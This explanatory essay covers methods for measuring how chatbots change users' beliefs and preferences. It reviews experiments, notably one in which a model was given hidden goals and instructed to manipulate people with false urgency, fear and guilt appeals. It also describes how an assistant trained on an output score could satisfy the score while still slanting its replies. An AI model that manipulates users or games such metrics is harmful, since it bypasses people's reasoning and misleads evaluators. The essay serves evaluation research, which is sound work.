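# Measuring How Deployed AI Changes What People Believe and Want: Testing the User and the System Together

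## What is being measured, and in whom

People ask chatbots about pensions, symptoms, elections and quarrels with relatives, and some of them come away believing or wanting something different. Measuring those changes is a young branch of AI evaluation, the practice of testing AI systems for performance and harm. Most evaluation so far uses output tests, in which the evaluator gives a language model a prompt and scores the reply without measuring its effect on anyone. To measure that effect, the evaluator needs to have people use the system and then see what they believe, want or do.

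In *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations should cover the interaction between human and AI as well as the model. In one of their examples, a fluent, authoritative answer to an ambiguous management problem may contain no error and still discourage the manager from seeking a second opinion. The paper is conceptual and has no data. Evaluators can use it to decide what to examine, but they still need to measure whether such answers discourage managers, how often, and which managers are affected.

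### Model, system and configuration

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with its architecture (the arrangement in which a computer combines them). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act makes a similar distinction, under which a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. In a chatbot, the added components usually include standing instructions from the operator, a memory of earlier conversations, tools such as web search, and filters.

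The line between model and system can decide who is at fault. Sun and colleagues recount a case in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of an app named AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model because system-level components had drawn the material out. Usage is still loose, however. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) use "AI system" for a model, perhaps with extra training and filters, that is ready to go into a product, which leaves out the product's interface. Anyone comparing two evaluations should check what each team meant by "system".

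Neither word has room for the user. Yet whether a false statement misleads anyone depends, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, on who is using the system, for what purpose and in what circumstances. The object of study is therefore a user-system configuration, or configuration for short: a particular kind of user together with the model, its instructions, memory, interface and setting of use. (The US standards institute NIST has a similar phrase, "human-AI configuration", in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024).)

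Some evidence suggests that the user's side of the configuration matters. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults held four weekly conversations with one of four models about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Reported changes of opinion were larger among people who trusted language models more, who were more agreeable and extraverted, and who enjoyed effortful thinking. But everyone in the study talked to a model, and participants reported their own changes of opinion. The study therefore shows who felt their opinions had changed, but doesn't establish that the conversations changed them.

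The definitions from here on use an invented example. A bank gives its customers a savings assistant, a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. Some customers are novices who have never held an investment, and others are experienced savers. The bank offers a low-risk fund and a high-risk fund, and the outcome is the percentage of their savings that a customer would put in the high-risk fund. A novice using the assistant with its memory on is one configuration, and an experienced saver using the same assistant is another, even though the model and its instructions are identical.

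A result about a configuration is only as useful as the record of what the configuration was. The record should contain:

- the model's provider, exact version and dates of use;
- the operator's instructions, word for word, and any settings the operator chose;
- what the system remembers about a user, and for how long;
- the tools and sources of information it can draw on;
- the interface, including labels, warnings and the order in which options appear;
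- the setting: the task, what is at stake, the country, and the number and length of sessions;
- the users: how the evaluator recruited them, what they already knew, and how far they trusted AI.

Evaluators often fail to specify even which model they tested. *GUIDE-LLM*, a consensus checklist for behavioural research with language models, tells researchers to avoid labels like "ChatGPT" and to give names as specific as "GPT-4o-mini-2024-12-17", according to the version reproduced in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026). That study's own entry under the item names OpenAI's gpt-4o as its conversation partner, with no dated version. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires the model's name, its version and the date of the study, even where a commercial product hides other details. A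 provider can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so without those details nobody can tell which model the participants used.

### What can change in a person

A commuter who thinks the bus is usually late holds a belief, which is a view about how things are. Her dislike of the bus company is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something. She would rather arrive on time than save two pounds on the fare, which is a preference because it concerns what she wants or values. Driving to work is her behaviour.

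Suppose a friend shows her that the buses have become punctual, and she starts taking one. Her belief and behaviour have changed, but she wants what she wanted before. If the friend instead persuades her to care more about the two pounds than about the time, she has undergone a preference shift, a change in what she wants or values rather than in what she believes about the options. She takes the bus in both cases, so someone watching her at the bus stop could not tell which change had occurred.

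The outcome in the invented savings case has this difficulty. A customer may raise the high-risk share because the assistant has convinced him that the fund earns more, or because he has come to mind losses less, and the number from 0 to 100 is the same either way. He is also only saying what he would do, and may never move the money.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the sense used here, is influence by any method directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. A friend who lays out a used car's repair bills to talk you out of buying it is persuading you. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, like the seller who invents a rival buyer due within the hour. (Whether manipulation also requires intent is disputed.)

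*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The paper defines an output as manipulative if it meets three conditions: it is likely to convince users to form, reinforce or change a belief, preference or behaviour; it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information; and it does so in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The paper treats coercion, which works through threats or irresistible incentives, as separate from both.

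They also concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. In their example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence on the benefits of exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session. It therefore makes more sense to apply the label to particular techniques than to whole conversations, and evaluators who count manipulation generally count techniques.

### Propensity and efficacy

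Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, which an evaluator can measure from transcripts. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after they use the system, relative to a comparison group that did something else. Measuring efficacy therefore requires human participants in both groups.

Both terms come from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind experiment on the company's own Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers recruited 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India and gave them tasks in public policy, finance or health. The finance task closely resembles the invented savings assistant example. Participants divided a hypothetical sum (£1,000 in the UK) between a stable fund and a risky one, spent at least five exchanges with a model that promoted one of the two, and then divided the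 sum again. For some participants, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative techniques. For others, they gave it the same kind of goal but didn't mention such techniques and told it not to deceive. A comparison group had no chatbot and instead turned over cards with arguments that favoured one fund.

To measure propensity, the team had another language model search the transcripts of the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of responses under instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% without them. To measure efficacy, the team counted people who changed their position or took a small step such as staking part of a bonus. Akbulut and colleagues call this "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because a fair argument in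 the same conversation may have changed the participant's mind. Their measure of "belief change" also includes preferences, such as which of two food supplements a participant favours in the health task.

### What a causal effect is

Imagine one customer of the invented bank who would put 55 in the high-risk fund after talking to the assistant and 45 after reading a plain page of facts about the two funds. The assistant's effect on her is 10 points. Nobody can observe it, because she does one or the other and the remaining number stays hypothetical. Evaluators therefore work with averages:

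*causal effect = average outcome under the configuration − average outcome under the comparison condition*

Both averages are for the same population of users, one if all of them had used the assistant and the other if all of them had read the page.

Comparing customers who choose to use the assistant with customers who don't will usually give the wrong estimate of its effect. Suppose the customers who use it are bolder to begin with and would have averaged 46 without it, while the rest average 34. The assistant raises its users' average to 52. The bank reports a gap of 18 points between the two groups, but the assistant caused only 6 of those points.

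Random assignment removes the problem. If a coin decides who gets the assistant, boldness, wealth and age have no bearing on which group a customer lands in, and in large groups such traits come out nearly even. The page readers then stand in for what the assistant's users would have done. Say the bank assigns 1,000 customers to each condition, half of them novices. The page readers average 40 and the assistant's users average 46, so the estimated effect is 6 points. Chance still leaves some unevenness between the groups, and a 95% confidence interval expresses it as a range, here from about 4 to 8 points. (A method that produces such ranges captures the true effect in 95 of 100 repetitions.)

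In the invented trial, the average rise of 6 points describes neither group well. Novices go from 38 to 49, a rise of 11 points, while experienced savers go from 42 to 43. The average would also change if the bank's customers became mostly novices, even if the assistant stayed the same.

### Reading the numbers

Studies report effects in several units, and the same result can look large in one and modest in another.

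A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. If it is 20 in the invented trial, and the answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the page readers' answers fall between 20 and 60. An effect of 6 points is then 0.3 standard deviations. This unit lets an evaluator compare outcomes measured on different scales. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, some participants used a model that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. They rated its helpfulness on a five-point scale at 3.90 on average in finance and 2.71 in health, with standard deviations of 1.20 and 1.41. The difference is about 0.9 standard deviations, three times the invented savings effect. But the unit depends on who took part. Among customers who mostly agreed with one another, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 6 points would be 0.6 standard deviations.

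Percentage points are the difference between two percentages. Suppose 31% of page readers and 42% of the assistant's users would put more than half their savings in the high-risk fund. The difference is 11 percentage points. Because 42 is about 1.35 times 31, the same difference could also correctly be called a 35% rise, which makes it look larger.

Odds ratios are the easiest measure to misread. The odds of an event are the number of people to whom it happened divided by the number to whom it did not, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In the finance task, Akbulut and colleagues looked at participants who had no initial lean against the fund being promoted, and counted those who moved at least half of their remaining money into the fund they already favoured. When the model was instructed to manipulate, 316 of 644 participants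 moved that much, compared with 99 of 588 who saw the cards. The odds are 316/328, or 0.96, and 99/489, or 0.20, which gives an odds ratio of 4.76. The percentages are 49% and 17%, a difference of 32 percentage points, so participants in the first group were just under three times as likely to move that much, not nearly five times as the odds ratio might suggest.

The percentage-point change implied by an odds ratio depends on the baseline rate. An earlier debate experiment that Carrillo and colleagues cite found that GPT-4, given basic demographic facts about its opponent, raised the odds of a change of opinion by 81.7% relative to human debaters, an odds ratio of about 1.82. If 50% of people would change their minds after debating a human, this means about 65% would after debating GPT-4, while a baseline of 10% would rise to about 17%.

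Whatever unit is used, a figure can't show an effect without a comparison. In the health task, 59% of the equivalent participants moved strongly towards the supplement they already favoured after talking to the manipulative model, a higher share than the 49% in finance. But 58% of those who only turned over cards made the same shift. The odds ratio is 1.04, with a confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.32, so the data are compatible with no effect.

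An evaluator who tells the invented bank that its assistant raises the high-risk share by 6 points therefore has three questions to answer. How large is the change, in which outcome and for which customers? Is the comparison with a page of facts, a human adviser, or what the customers would have chosen if left alone? What caused the change? Random assignment can establish a system effect, meaning a change that the system in use causes in its users, regardless of what anyone intended. Here it can show that the assistant as a whole caused the 6-point rise, but not whether this happened because the bank's instructions favoured the riskier fund, because training had rewarded the model for agreeing with people, or because the novices arrived half-persuaded and the assistant encouraged them.

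## Deciding whether testing the model's outputs is enough

The bank in the invented example enrolled 2,000 customers and found that its savings assistant raises the high-risk share by 6 points. It could instead have had a second language model count the assistant's pushy replies, for a fraction of the cost. Which test the bank needs depends on what it wants to claim about the assistant.

The argument for involving customers goes like this:

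1. An attempt at persuasion has an effect only if somebody's beliefs, wants or behaviour change.
2. The same model, and perhaps even the same words, can change one person a great deal and another hardly at all.
3. Changes can build up over many replies, none of which looks harmful when read alone.
4. So nobody can establish the effect from scores of the model's outputs alone.

Akbulut and colleagues give a similar reason for recruiting people. They call manipulation "dyadic" because an attempt succeeds only if a human changes their view in response, so they consider benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts) insufficient alone. The conclusion is sound, but benchmarks can still be useful. Researchers may find an output score that predicts effects on people, and an evaluator may have good reasons to care about what a model writes even when it doesn't change anyone.

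### Conduct and effects

Suppose an assistant tells a user that an offer closes at midnight when it has no closing date. The user ignores the message and loses no money, but most people would say that the assistant had treated her badly. Akbulut and colleagues call this process harm, the harm of trying to bypass someone's reasoning, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm requires that the attempt succeed and leave the person worse off.

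Output tests can measure process harm fairly directly, since a false deadline appears in the transcript. A bank whose own rules forbid invented deadlines only needs to know whether the assistant invents them. But Article 5 of the EU AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues read it, prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and a count of false deadlines doesn't establish whether such harm occurred or was likely.

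The effect of persuasion is therefore a change in a person, almost by definition, but that is no reason to test people when the question is about the model's conduct.

### What the user contributes

Some of the clearest evidence that users matter comes from experiments in which researchers changed only what people believed about their conversation partner. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies that Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some that they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. A large language model wrote the replies in both conditions, with instructions to argue for the opposite of the participant's initial opinion.

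People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. They disagreed openly less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino attributes this to what people assume about AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than a person, and many described its position as fixed or hard-coded, so they saw little point in trying to change it. Arguing makes people come up with reasons for what they already think, which strengthens their view, and those who only listened missed out on that protection.

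Three variations fit this explanation. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded. The same happened when participants had an explicit goal of persuading their partner. Tomaino reports that the AI lost its advantage when participants received a message they couldn't answer.

An evaluator who inspected the model and its instructions would have found nothing to explain why one group moved further. But the experiments don't show that identical words affect people differently. The model responds to objections, so conversations with participants who objected presumably diverged from those with participants who listened after the first exchange. In the variation where participants couldn't reply, the difference between the groups disappeared. Still, both groups had the same model under the same instructions, which is enough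 to show that a description of what was tested should include the user. The finding's practical importance is harder to judge, because Tomaino's account for general readers gives no sample or effect sizes.

Other studies disagree about whether it matters that people think they are dealing with AI. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes work by Tormala and Lu, who found people more receptive to opposing messages when told that an AI had written them. Their explanation, which differs from Tomaino's, is that people consider AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. The magazine Reason reports a debate study in which participants who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. However, these participants judged for themselves whether their opponent was an AI, and agreeing with it may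 have made them more likely to think so.

By contrast, an experiment covered in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* found that talking with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as one. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI wrote in slightly simpler and less varied language, but their change in belief was no different. One possible reason for the conflict is that evidence can count against a conspiracy theory but not against a liking for evening exercise, and arguing back may protect people less when the other side has the facts. None of these studies tested that explanation.

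A user's existing view also seems to matter. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* carries a University of Michigan report on 482 US adults who considered a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. They made a choice, rated how strongly they believed in it, and then read an AI response that either supported or challenged their reasoning. Support made them more confident, but a challenge didn't significantly reduce their confidence. If that pattern holds more widely, a chatbot that argues for forgiveness will make people who had already decided to forgive more confident and leave the others' confidence roughly unchanged. Scoring only the quality of the chatbot's argument would not reveal this difference.

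However, not every difference between users matters. In the study behind PsyPost's *a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*, Jillian Fisher and colleagues found that a politically biased chatbot shifted people's views regardless of their party. Greater knowledge of AI may have reduced the influence. An evaluator who grouped participants only by party, the obvious choice, would have missed this possible effect.

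Users also change what the model writes. An article from the business school MIT Sloan describes consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case. The more they challenged it, the more strongly it argued for its original answer. A test made up of single questions would never produce that behaviour, because nobody challenges the model's answers. So even an evaluator who studies only outputs has to decide which users the model is responding to.

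In the invented trial, the assistant moved novices by 11 points and experienced savers by 1. If its replies to both groups were equally courteous and accurate, an output test would give the assistant a single good score, and the bank would not learn that almost all of the effect was on novices.

### Effects that build up

Replies that are harmless individually can add up to a harmful influence. Suppose a customer of the invented bank asks the assistant twenty questions over a month. In eighteen answers it mentions a recent gain in the high-risk fund, and in two it mentions a loss. Every statement is true, so a judge who reads the answers one at a time passes all twenty, but the customer ends the month with a distorted picture of the fund.

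But a judge who read the twenty answers together would notice the slant without studying any customers. The example therefore supports scoring whole histories instead of single replies. It supports measuring people only when the evaluator wants to know how much such a slant influences them, or which people it influences.

There is little evidence for the build-up itself, and some short studies found that conversation had no added effect. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), 200 participants considered controversial civil policies in Hebrew, either by reading static text or by chatting live on the messaging app Telegram. Opinions changed significantly in both formats, whether the arguments came from a human or a language model. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports similar results from work on moderating political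 views, where neither heavily customised messages nor in-depth conversations seemed to work better than a single basic argument.

These results count against the assumption that a dialogue must be more persuasive than a leaflet. They don't cover slow change, because testing for that would require people to use a system for weeks or months while a comparison group went without it. The premise remains plausible and largely untested for an assistant with a long memory, or for a companion chatbot that somebody talks to every night.

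### The Google DeepMind study

The most direct test of whether a model's conduct predicts its effect on users is the study by Akbulut and colleagues, who measured both. They ran nine experiments with 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. In each of the three domains, they assigned about a third of the participants to the information cards, a third to the model instructed to manipulate (the "instructed" model) and a third to the model given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive (the "goal-only" model).

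Because the cards were one-sided too, the study can't say how either model compares with leaving people alone.

In the policy task, participants rated their support for a proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model or the cards then argued for or against it. British participants might consider live facial recognition by the police, and Indian participants a plan to replace farm subsidies with cash. Afterwards the researchers asked whether they would sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group that did not actually exist. The health task presented two invented supplements, one more effective and one with less risk of side effects. Participants could then consult an adviser and spend some of their bonus on a trial supply. In the finance task, participants could ask to meet a financial adviser and stake a bonus on their chosen investments.

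The team recorded four outcomes. They counted a belief as "strengthened" if a participant who began neutral or on the favoured side moved further that way, and as "flipped" if someone who began on the opposite side crossed the midpoint. The other two outcomes were a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition, and a commitment of money. The table shows where the researchers found statistically significant differences.

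| Domain | Strengthened belief | Flipped belief | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Both models above cards | Both models above cards | Both models above cards | None found |
| Finance | Instructed above goal-only; both above cards | Both models above cards | None found | Both models above cards |
| Health | Goal-only below cards | Instructed above goal-only and cards | None found | None found |

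In the policy conversations, both models moved people more than the cards did on three of the four outcomes, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two models on any of them. However, the instructed model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies, against 8.8% for the other model. An evaluator who had only these counts would have judged the instructed model far more dangerous, and would not have learned that the more restrained model was also persuasive.

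This is good evidence against treating a technique count as a measure of effect, but it has limits. A difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist, and the team didn't set out to show that the two models were equally effective. They also counted techniques only in the policy domain, where they had validated the judge against human annotations. In finance and health, the instructed model outperformed the goal-only model on one outcome each. It probably used more manipulative techniques there too, in which case those results are compatible with a link between technique count and effect. The goal-only model was also told not to deceive, while the instructed model was not, so their instructions differed in more than one way.

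The team also looked at individual techniques. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the model's favour, while maligning other groups and creating doubt about the participant's surroundings were associated with more change of belief. The researchers describe these correlations as exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons. They also did not assign techniques to conversations at random. A model might appeal to fear mainly when a participant is resisting. Appeals to fear would then be more common in failed conversations without having caused the failure. The consultants' objections made the model defend its position more firmly, which suggests that this explanation is plausible.

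Results in one domain did not reliably predict results in the others. Relative to the cards, the models were most effective in finance, less so in policy and least effective in health, where the goal-only model strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues offer two explanations for the health result. The model's built-in safeguards may have made it duller, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health. The health cards may also have been unusually convincing, because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups. If the second explanation is right, the model may have been no weaker in health than in the other domains, but was compared with more convincing cards.

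The results also differed by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US, 22 were significant, while most comparisons between the UK and the US were not. Indian participants were more likely to commit to action in policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs, so a team that recorded only beliefs would have drawn the wrong conclusion about behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test in the countries where people will use a system.

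That advice is sensible, but the comparisons don't quite establish that the model's influence varied by country, because they use outcome rates pooled across experimental conditions. If people in India sign more petitions whatever they have read, the pooled rates will differ even if the model has the same effect everywhere. An evaluator would have to calculate the difference in outcomes between the model and the cards within each country, then compare those differences across countries. Participants in different countries also considered different policies, and those in India had different funds, so some of the variation may come from the material.

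The researchers acknowledge further limits. The stakes were small because it would be unethical to cause participants real harm. The conversations were in text, and all the results concern one model. The researchers did not study influence on groups or highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that influence may be harder to achieve outside an experiment.

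### The case for testing outputs alone

The practical case for output tests is strong. They are cheap, and an evaluator can run the same prompts on every new version of a model and compare the results. They also work before the system has any ordinary users. Akbulut and colleagues accept this, and regard model behaviour as the main target of evaluation before release because evaluators can capture it reliably at that stage.

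Tests on people, by contrast, can require too many participants to cover every configuration. If the invented bank wanted to cover two levels of experience, memory on and off, three interfaces and five languages, it would have 60 configurations to test. With 500 customers in each, the number of novices who used the assistant in the invented trial, it would need 30,000 people, plus a comparison group. The provider would probably replace the model before the bank finished.

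These advantages are smaller than they seem. Because outputs depend on users and instructions, output tests also have to cover many configurations, even if each one costs less to test. The scores need checking against human judgement, which for the policy judge took 5,401 annotations from crowd-workers, plus more from experts and the team. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced real conversations with synthetic dialogues, the rate of manipulative techniques went up, so simulating the user can distort the results. Google DeepMind published earlier results from the same work in the model card for Gemini 3, and developers tend to issue model cards alongside major releases. A large developer can evidently test people on that schedule, though a small one may not be able to.

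Nobody has to test all 60 configurations either. The bank could start with the few in which customers have the most to lose, but it can't test just one and assume that the other 59 are similar.

A better argument for output tests is that some features of a text seem to go with persuasion. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that in a set of experiments on political persuasion, arguments packed with information were the most convincing, and the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. Akbulut and colleagues summarise that work as showing that factual richness mattered more than personalisation or model size. An evaluator can count factual claims and check whether they are true without recruiting participants.

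Researchers discovered by measuring people that the density of information in a model's outputs affects how persuasive they are. Before that, an evaluator might have counted flattery or emotional language just as confidently. The eight techniques that the DeepMind team counted don't include making many factual claims, so a test for manipulation could miss a model that persuades people this way, even if some of the claims are wrong.

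The moral argument is the hardest to dismiss. If manipulative conduct is wrong even when it fails, then an operator who finds false deadlines and appeals to guilt in a system's outputs has enough reason to remove them without first running a trial to see whether they work. This justifies holding a system back because of a bad output score, but a good score doesn't show that the system leaves its users' beliefs unchanged, since the goal-only model influenced people with far fewer manipulative replies.

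### When an output score can stand in for an effect

An initial study of people can make it unnecessary to measure them in every later test. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that if researchers found a strong association between a model's conduct and its effect on people, they could use the conduct as a proxy for that effect before release. Their own results were too mixed to support this use.

The invented bank could look for such a link by building versions of the assistant that differ in a single feature, such as how often a reply mentions the high-risk fund's gains without its losses. If the current assistant does so in 40% of replies, the bank could build two versions that do so less often, then assign customers at random to one of the three versions or to the page of facts.

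| Invented version | One-sided replies | Effect on novices | Effect on experienced savers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 3 points | 1 point |
| Medium | 25% | 7 points | 1 point |
| Current | 40% | 11 points | 1 point |

Among novices, the effect grows by about 2.7 points for every 10 percentage points of one-sided replies. If 30% of a fourth version's replies are one-sided, the bank can predict a rise of about 8 points among novices without another trial. The percentage doesn't help predict the effect on experienced savers, who move by 1 point whatever it is. If the bank had tested only experienced savers, it would have concluded that one-sided replies don't matter.

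A prediction like this is trustworthy only if the evaluator varied the feature deliberately. A correlation across ordinary conversations isn't enough because something else may explain it, just as appeals to fear may look ineffective when they aren't. The people in the trial should resemble the people who will use the system, and the domain and outcome should match as well. A link found for what novices say they would do with their savings may not hold for what they actually do, or for questions about medicine. The evaluator should also check the prediction on at least one version of the system that wasn't used to find the link, and be wary of predictions from scores outside the tested range. The trial above, for example, provides no evidence about an assistant whose replies are one-sided 80% of the time.

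Even a well-tested link between an output score and effects on people can fail once developers optimise for the score. If the bank trains its assistant to give fewer one-sided replies, the assistant may mention losses in every answer but put them at the end, after the customer has stopped reading. The score would fall, but the replies would still influence customers. A bank that uses an output score to steer training therefore needs to retest with people more often than one that only monitors the score.

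### A decision procedure

An evaluator deciding whether output tests are enough can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim that the evaluation has to support. "The assistant does not invent deadlines" concerns conduct, and an output test can support it, provided that it covers whole conversations and users who push back. "The assistant does not push novices towards the high-risk fund" concerns an effect and needs the remaining steps.
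2. Run the output test first in either case. If it turns up conduct that the operator would forbid regardless of its effect, fix that before recruiting anyone.
3. Look for an output score that experiments have tied to the effect in question, in the same domain and with similar users. If there is one and the new system falls within the tested range, use the score and report the prediction with its uncertainty.
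4. If there isn't, choose a small number of configurations to test on people. Give priority to those with many users, those in which a mistake would be costly, and those in which there is some reason to expect a large effect. For the invented bank, novices with the memory switched on would come first, with experienced savers as a contrast.
5. Assign people at random, measure the effect, and score the transcripts of the same conversations. The scores will help to show whether a cheaper test might do next time.
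6. If testing people before release is impossible, report the output results as findings about conduct and state that the effect is unknown. A limited release, with measurement in ordinary use, can then supply the missing evidence.
7. Repeat the decision when the model, its instructions, its memory or its interface changes, or when a different kind of user arrives. If the invented bank starts to advertise the assistant to school leavers, it has a new configuration to test even if nobody has altered a line of the software.

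## Choosing what to measure in the user

In the invented savings trial, the bank measured only the share of their savings that customers said they would put in the high-risk fund. It could also have asked what return they expected or how they felt about the fund, or waited to see where they put their money. These measures can give different results for the same assistant, so an evaluator should choose among them before the trial starts, not afterwards, when it is tempting to report whichever one changed.

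### What people say

A stated belief is the easiest answer to check. The bank can ask customers what average yearly return they expect from the high-risk fund and compare their answers with its own figures, which shows whether the assistant has informed or misled them. The comparison doesn't show whether the belief matters to them, since a customer may learn that the fund earns more and still not want to invest in it. She may also repeat the number the assistant just gave her without accepting it.

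Attitude questions, often on a scale from 1 to 7, are quick, and they work for subjects where nobody has a decision to make. But they don't require a trade-off, so a customer can give both funds a 6. They also have ceiling effects. If a customer has already given the high-risk fund a 7 and the assistant makes her like it more, her answer won't show the change.

A stated preference involves a trade-off, because a pound in one fund is not available for the other. But the average of such answers can hide how many people changed their minds. Carrillo and colleagues found that answers on their sliders clustered at 0, 50 and 100. If the bank's customers answer in the same way, the whole 6-point rise could come from 12 in every 100 customers moving from 50 to 100, with no change among the rest. The bank should look at the spread of answers as well as the average.

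All these questions share two problems. The first is that participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to find and answer accordingly. A customer who has just heard ten minutes of praise for the high-risk fund can guess much more easily than one who has read a neutral page of facts, so guessing alone could create a difference between the groups. Asking again some days later, in a survey that doesn't mention the assistant, makes the purpose harder to guess.

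The other problem is that asking a question can change the answer to the next one. A customer who writes down 38 before the conversation may feel bound by it afterwards, or may start thinking about risk for the first time. The bank can check for this by asking the opening question to only a random half of each group. If the final answers differ between the two halves, the opening question affected them.

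### Separating a preference shift from a belief change

Leila and Owen are two invented novice investors. Before talking to the assistant, each would have put 38% of their savings in the high-risk fund; afterwards, each would put in 49%. Leila has learned that the fund's returns are higher than she thought. Owen expects the same returns as before but has come to enjoy risk.

To tell them apart, the bank can ask about a choice with nothing left to learn. It describes two imaginary funds. One pays 3% for certain over the year, and the other has an even chance of gaining 14% or losing 4%, which is 5% on average. Before and after the conversation, Leila and Owen say what share of their savings they would put in the risky fund.

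| Invented customer | Expected return on the bank's high-risk fund | Share in the bank's high-risk fund | Share in the imaginary risky fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | 5%, then 8% | 38, then 49 | 38, then 38 |
| Owen | 5%, then 5% | 38, then 49 | 38, then 49 |

Nothing Leila has learned about the bank's fund applies to the imaginary one, so her answer stays at 38. Owen's answer changes even though the odds are the same both times, so his preferences have shifted.

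The bank can also run the test in reverse. If it convinces Leila that the fund's average return is 5% after all, her share should fall back to 38. Owen already believed that, so his share should stay at 49.

In a randomised trial the bank doesn't need a "before" answer from anyone. Suppose novices who used the assistant put an average of 42 in the imaginary risky fund, while novices who read the page of facts put in 38. The 4-point gap is evidence of a preference shift. The gap on the bank's own funds was 11 points, so changed beliefs probably account for much of the rest. (Subtracting one gap from the other gives only a rough split, because a person who enjoys risk may also respond more strongly to good news about returns.)

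The test fails if people don't accept the stated odds. Leila might suspect that risky funds generally do better than anyone admits and answer 45, which the bank would mistake for a change in what she wants. A gamble on a coin toss gives her less reason for suspicion, and asking her to repeat the odds shows whether she took them in. Owen's case is harder because his apparent taste for risk may really be a belief that a bad year wouldn't bother him much, and a question about an imaginary fund can't show whether he is right.

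One recent experiment went part of the way towards this test. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 US adults who had invested in the stock market to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with an AI and then rank them again. The companies were real but anonymous, and participants had cards with market data and arguments for and against each one. The researchers gave the AI a ranking to argue for and told it to use only the figures and arguments on the cards. For half the participants, the AI also tied its points to their own circumstances and values, such as their job, income or household. In that half, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and they moved further towards the AI's ranking. (Matching the AI's conversational style to the participant's personality had no reliable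 effect.)

Both halves had the same evidence, so new facts about the companies can't explain the gap. But participants' beliefs could still have differed. A participant who heard that a steady company suited someone with her income may have come to believe that it was the better choice for her, without any change in what she wanted from an investment. A further question about imaginary stocks would have helped to show whether participants' beliefs or wants had changed.

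The same experiment also shows how much the form of the question matters. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company. The gap between their ratings of the AI's first and last choices widened by about 27 points whether or not the AI had personal details. A team that had used only these ratings would have concluded that personal details made no difference. It is safest to use the form closest to the decision people will really face, which for the bank's customers is dividing up money.

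### Choices with real stakes

Signing a petition takes more commitment than saying you would sign it, because you have to hand over your name and email address. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults, that measured both attitudes and actions. Each participant talked to a leading AI model for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the model tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. A comparison group talked to a model about an unrelated, non-political topic such as recycling. Participants then rated their support for the petition and could sign it on a separate page. The researchers counted participants as having signed only if they completed every step.

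The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised support for the petitions, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. But the versions of the AI that most increased signing were not the ones that most increased support.

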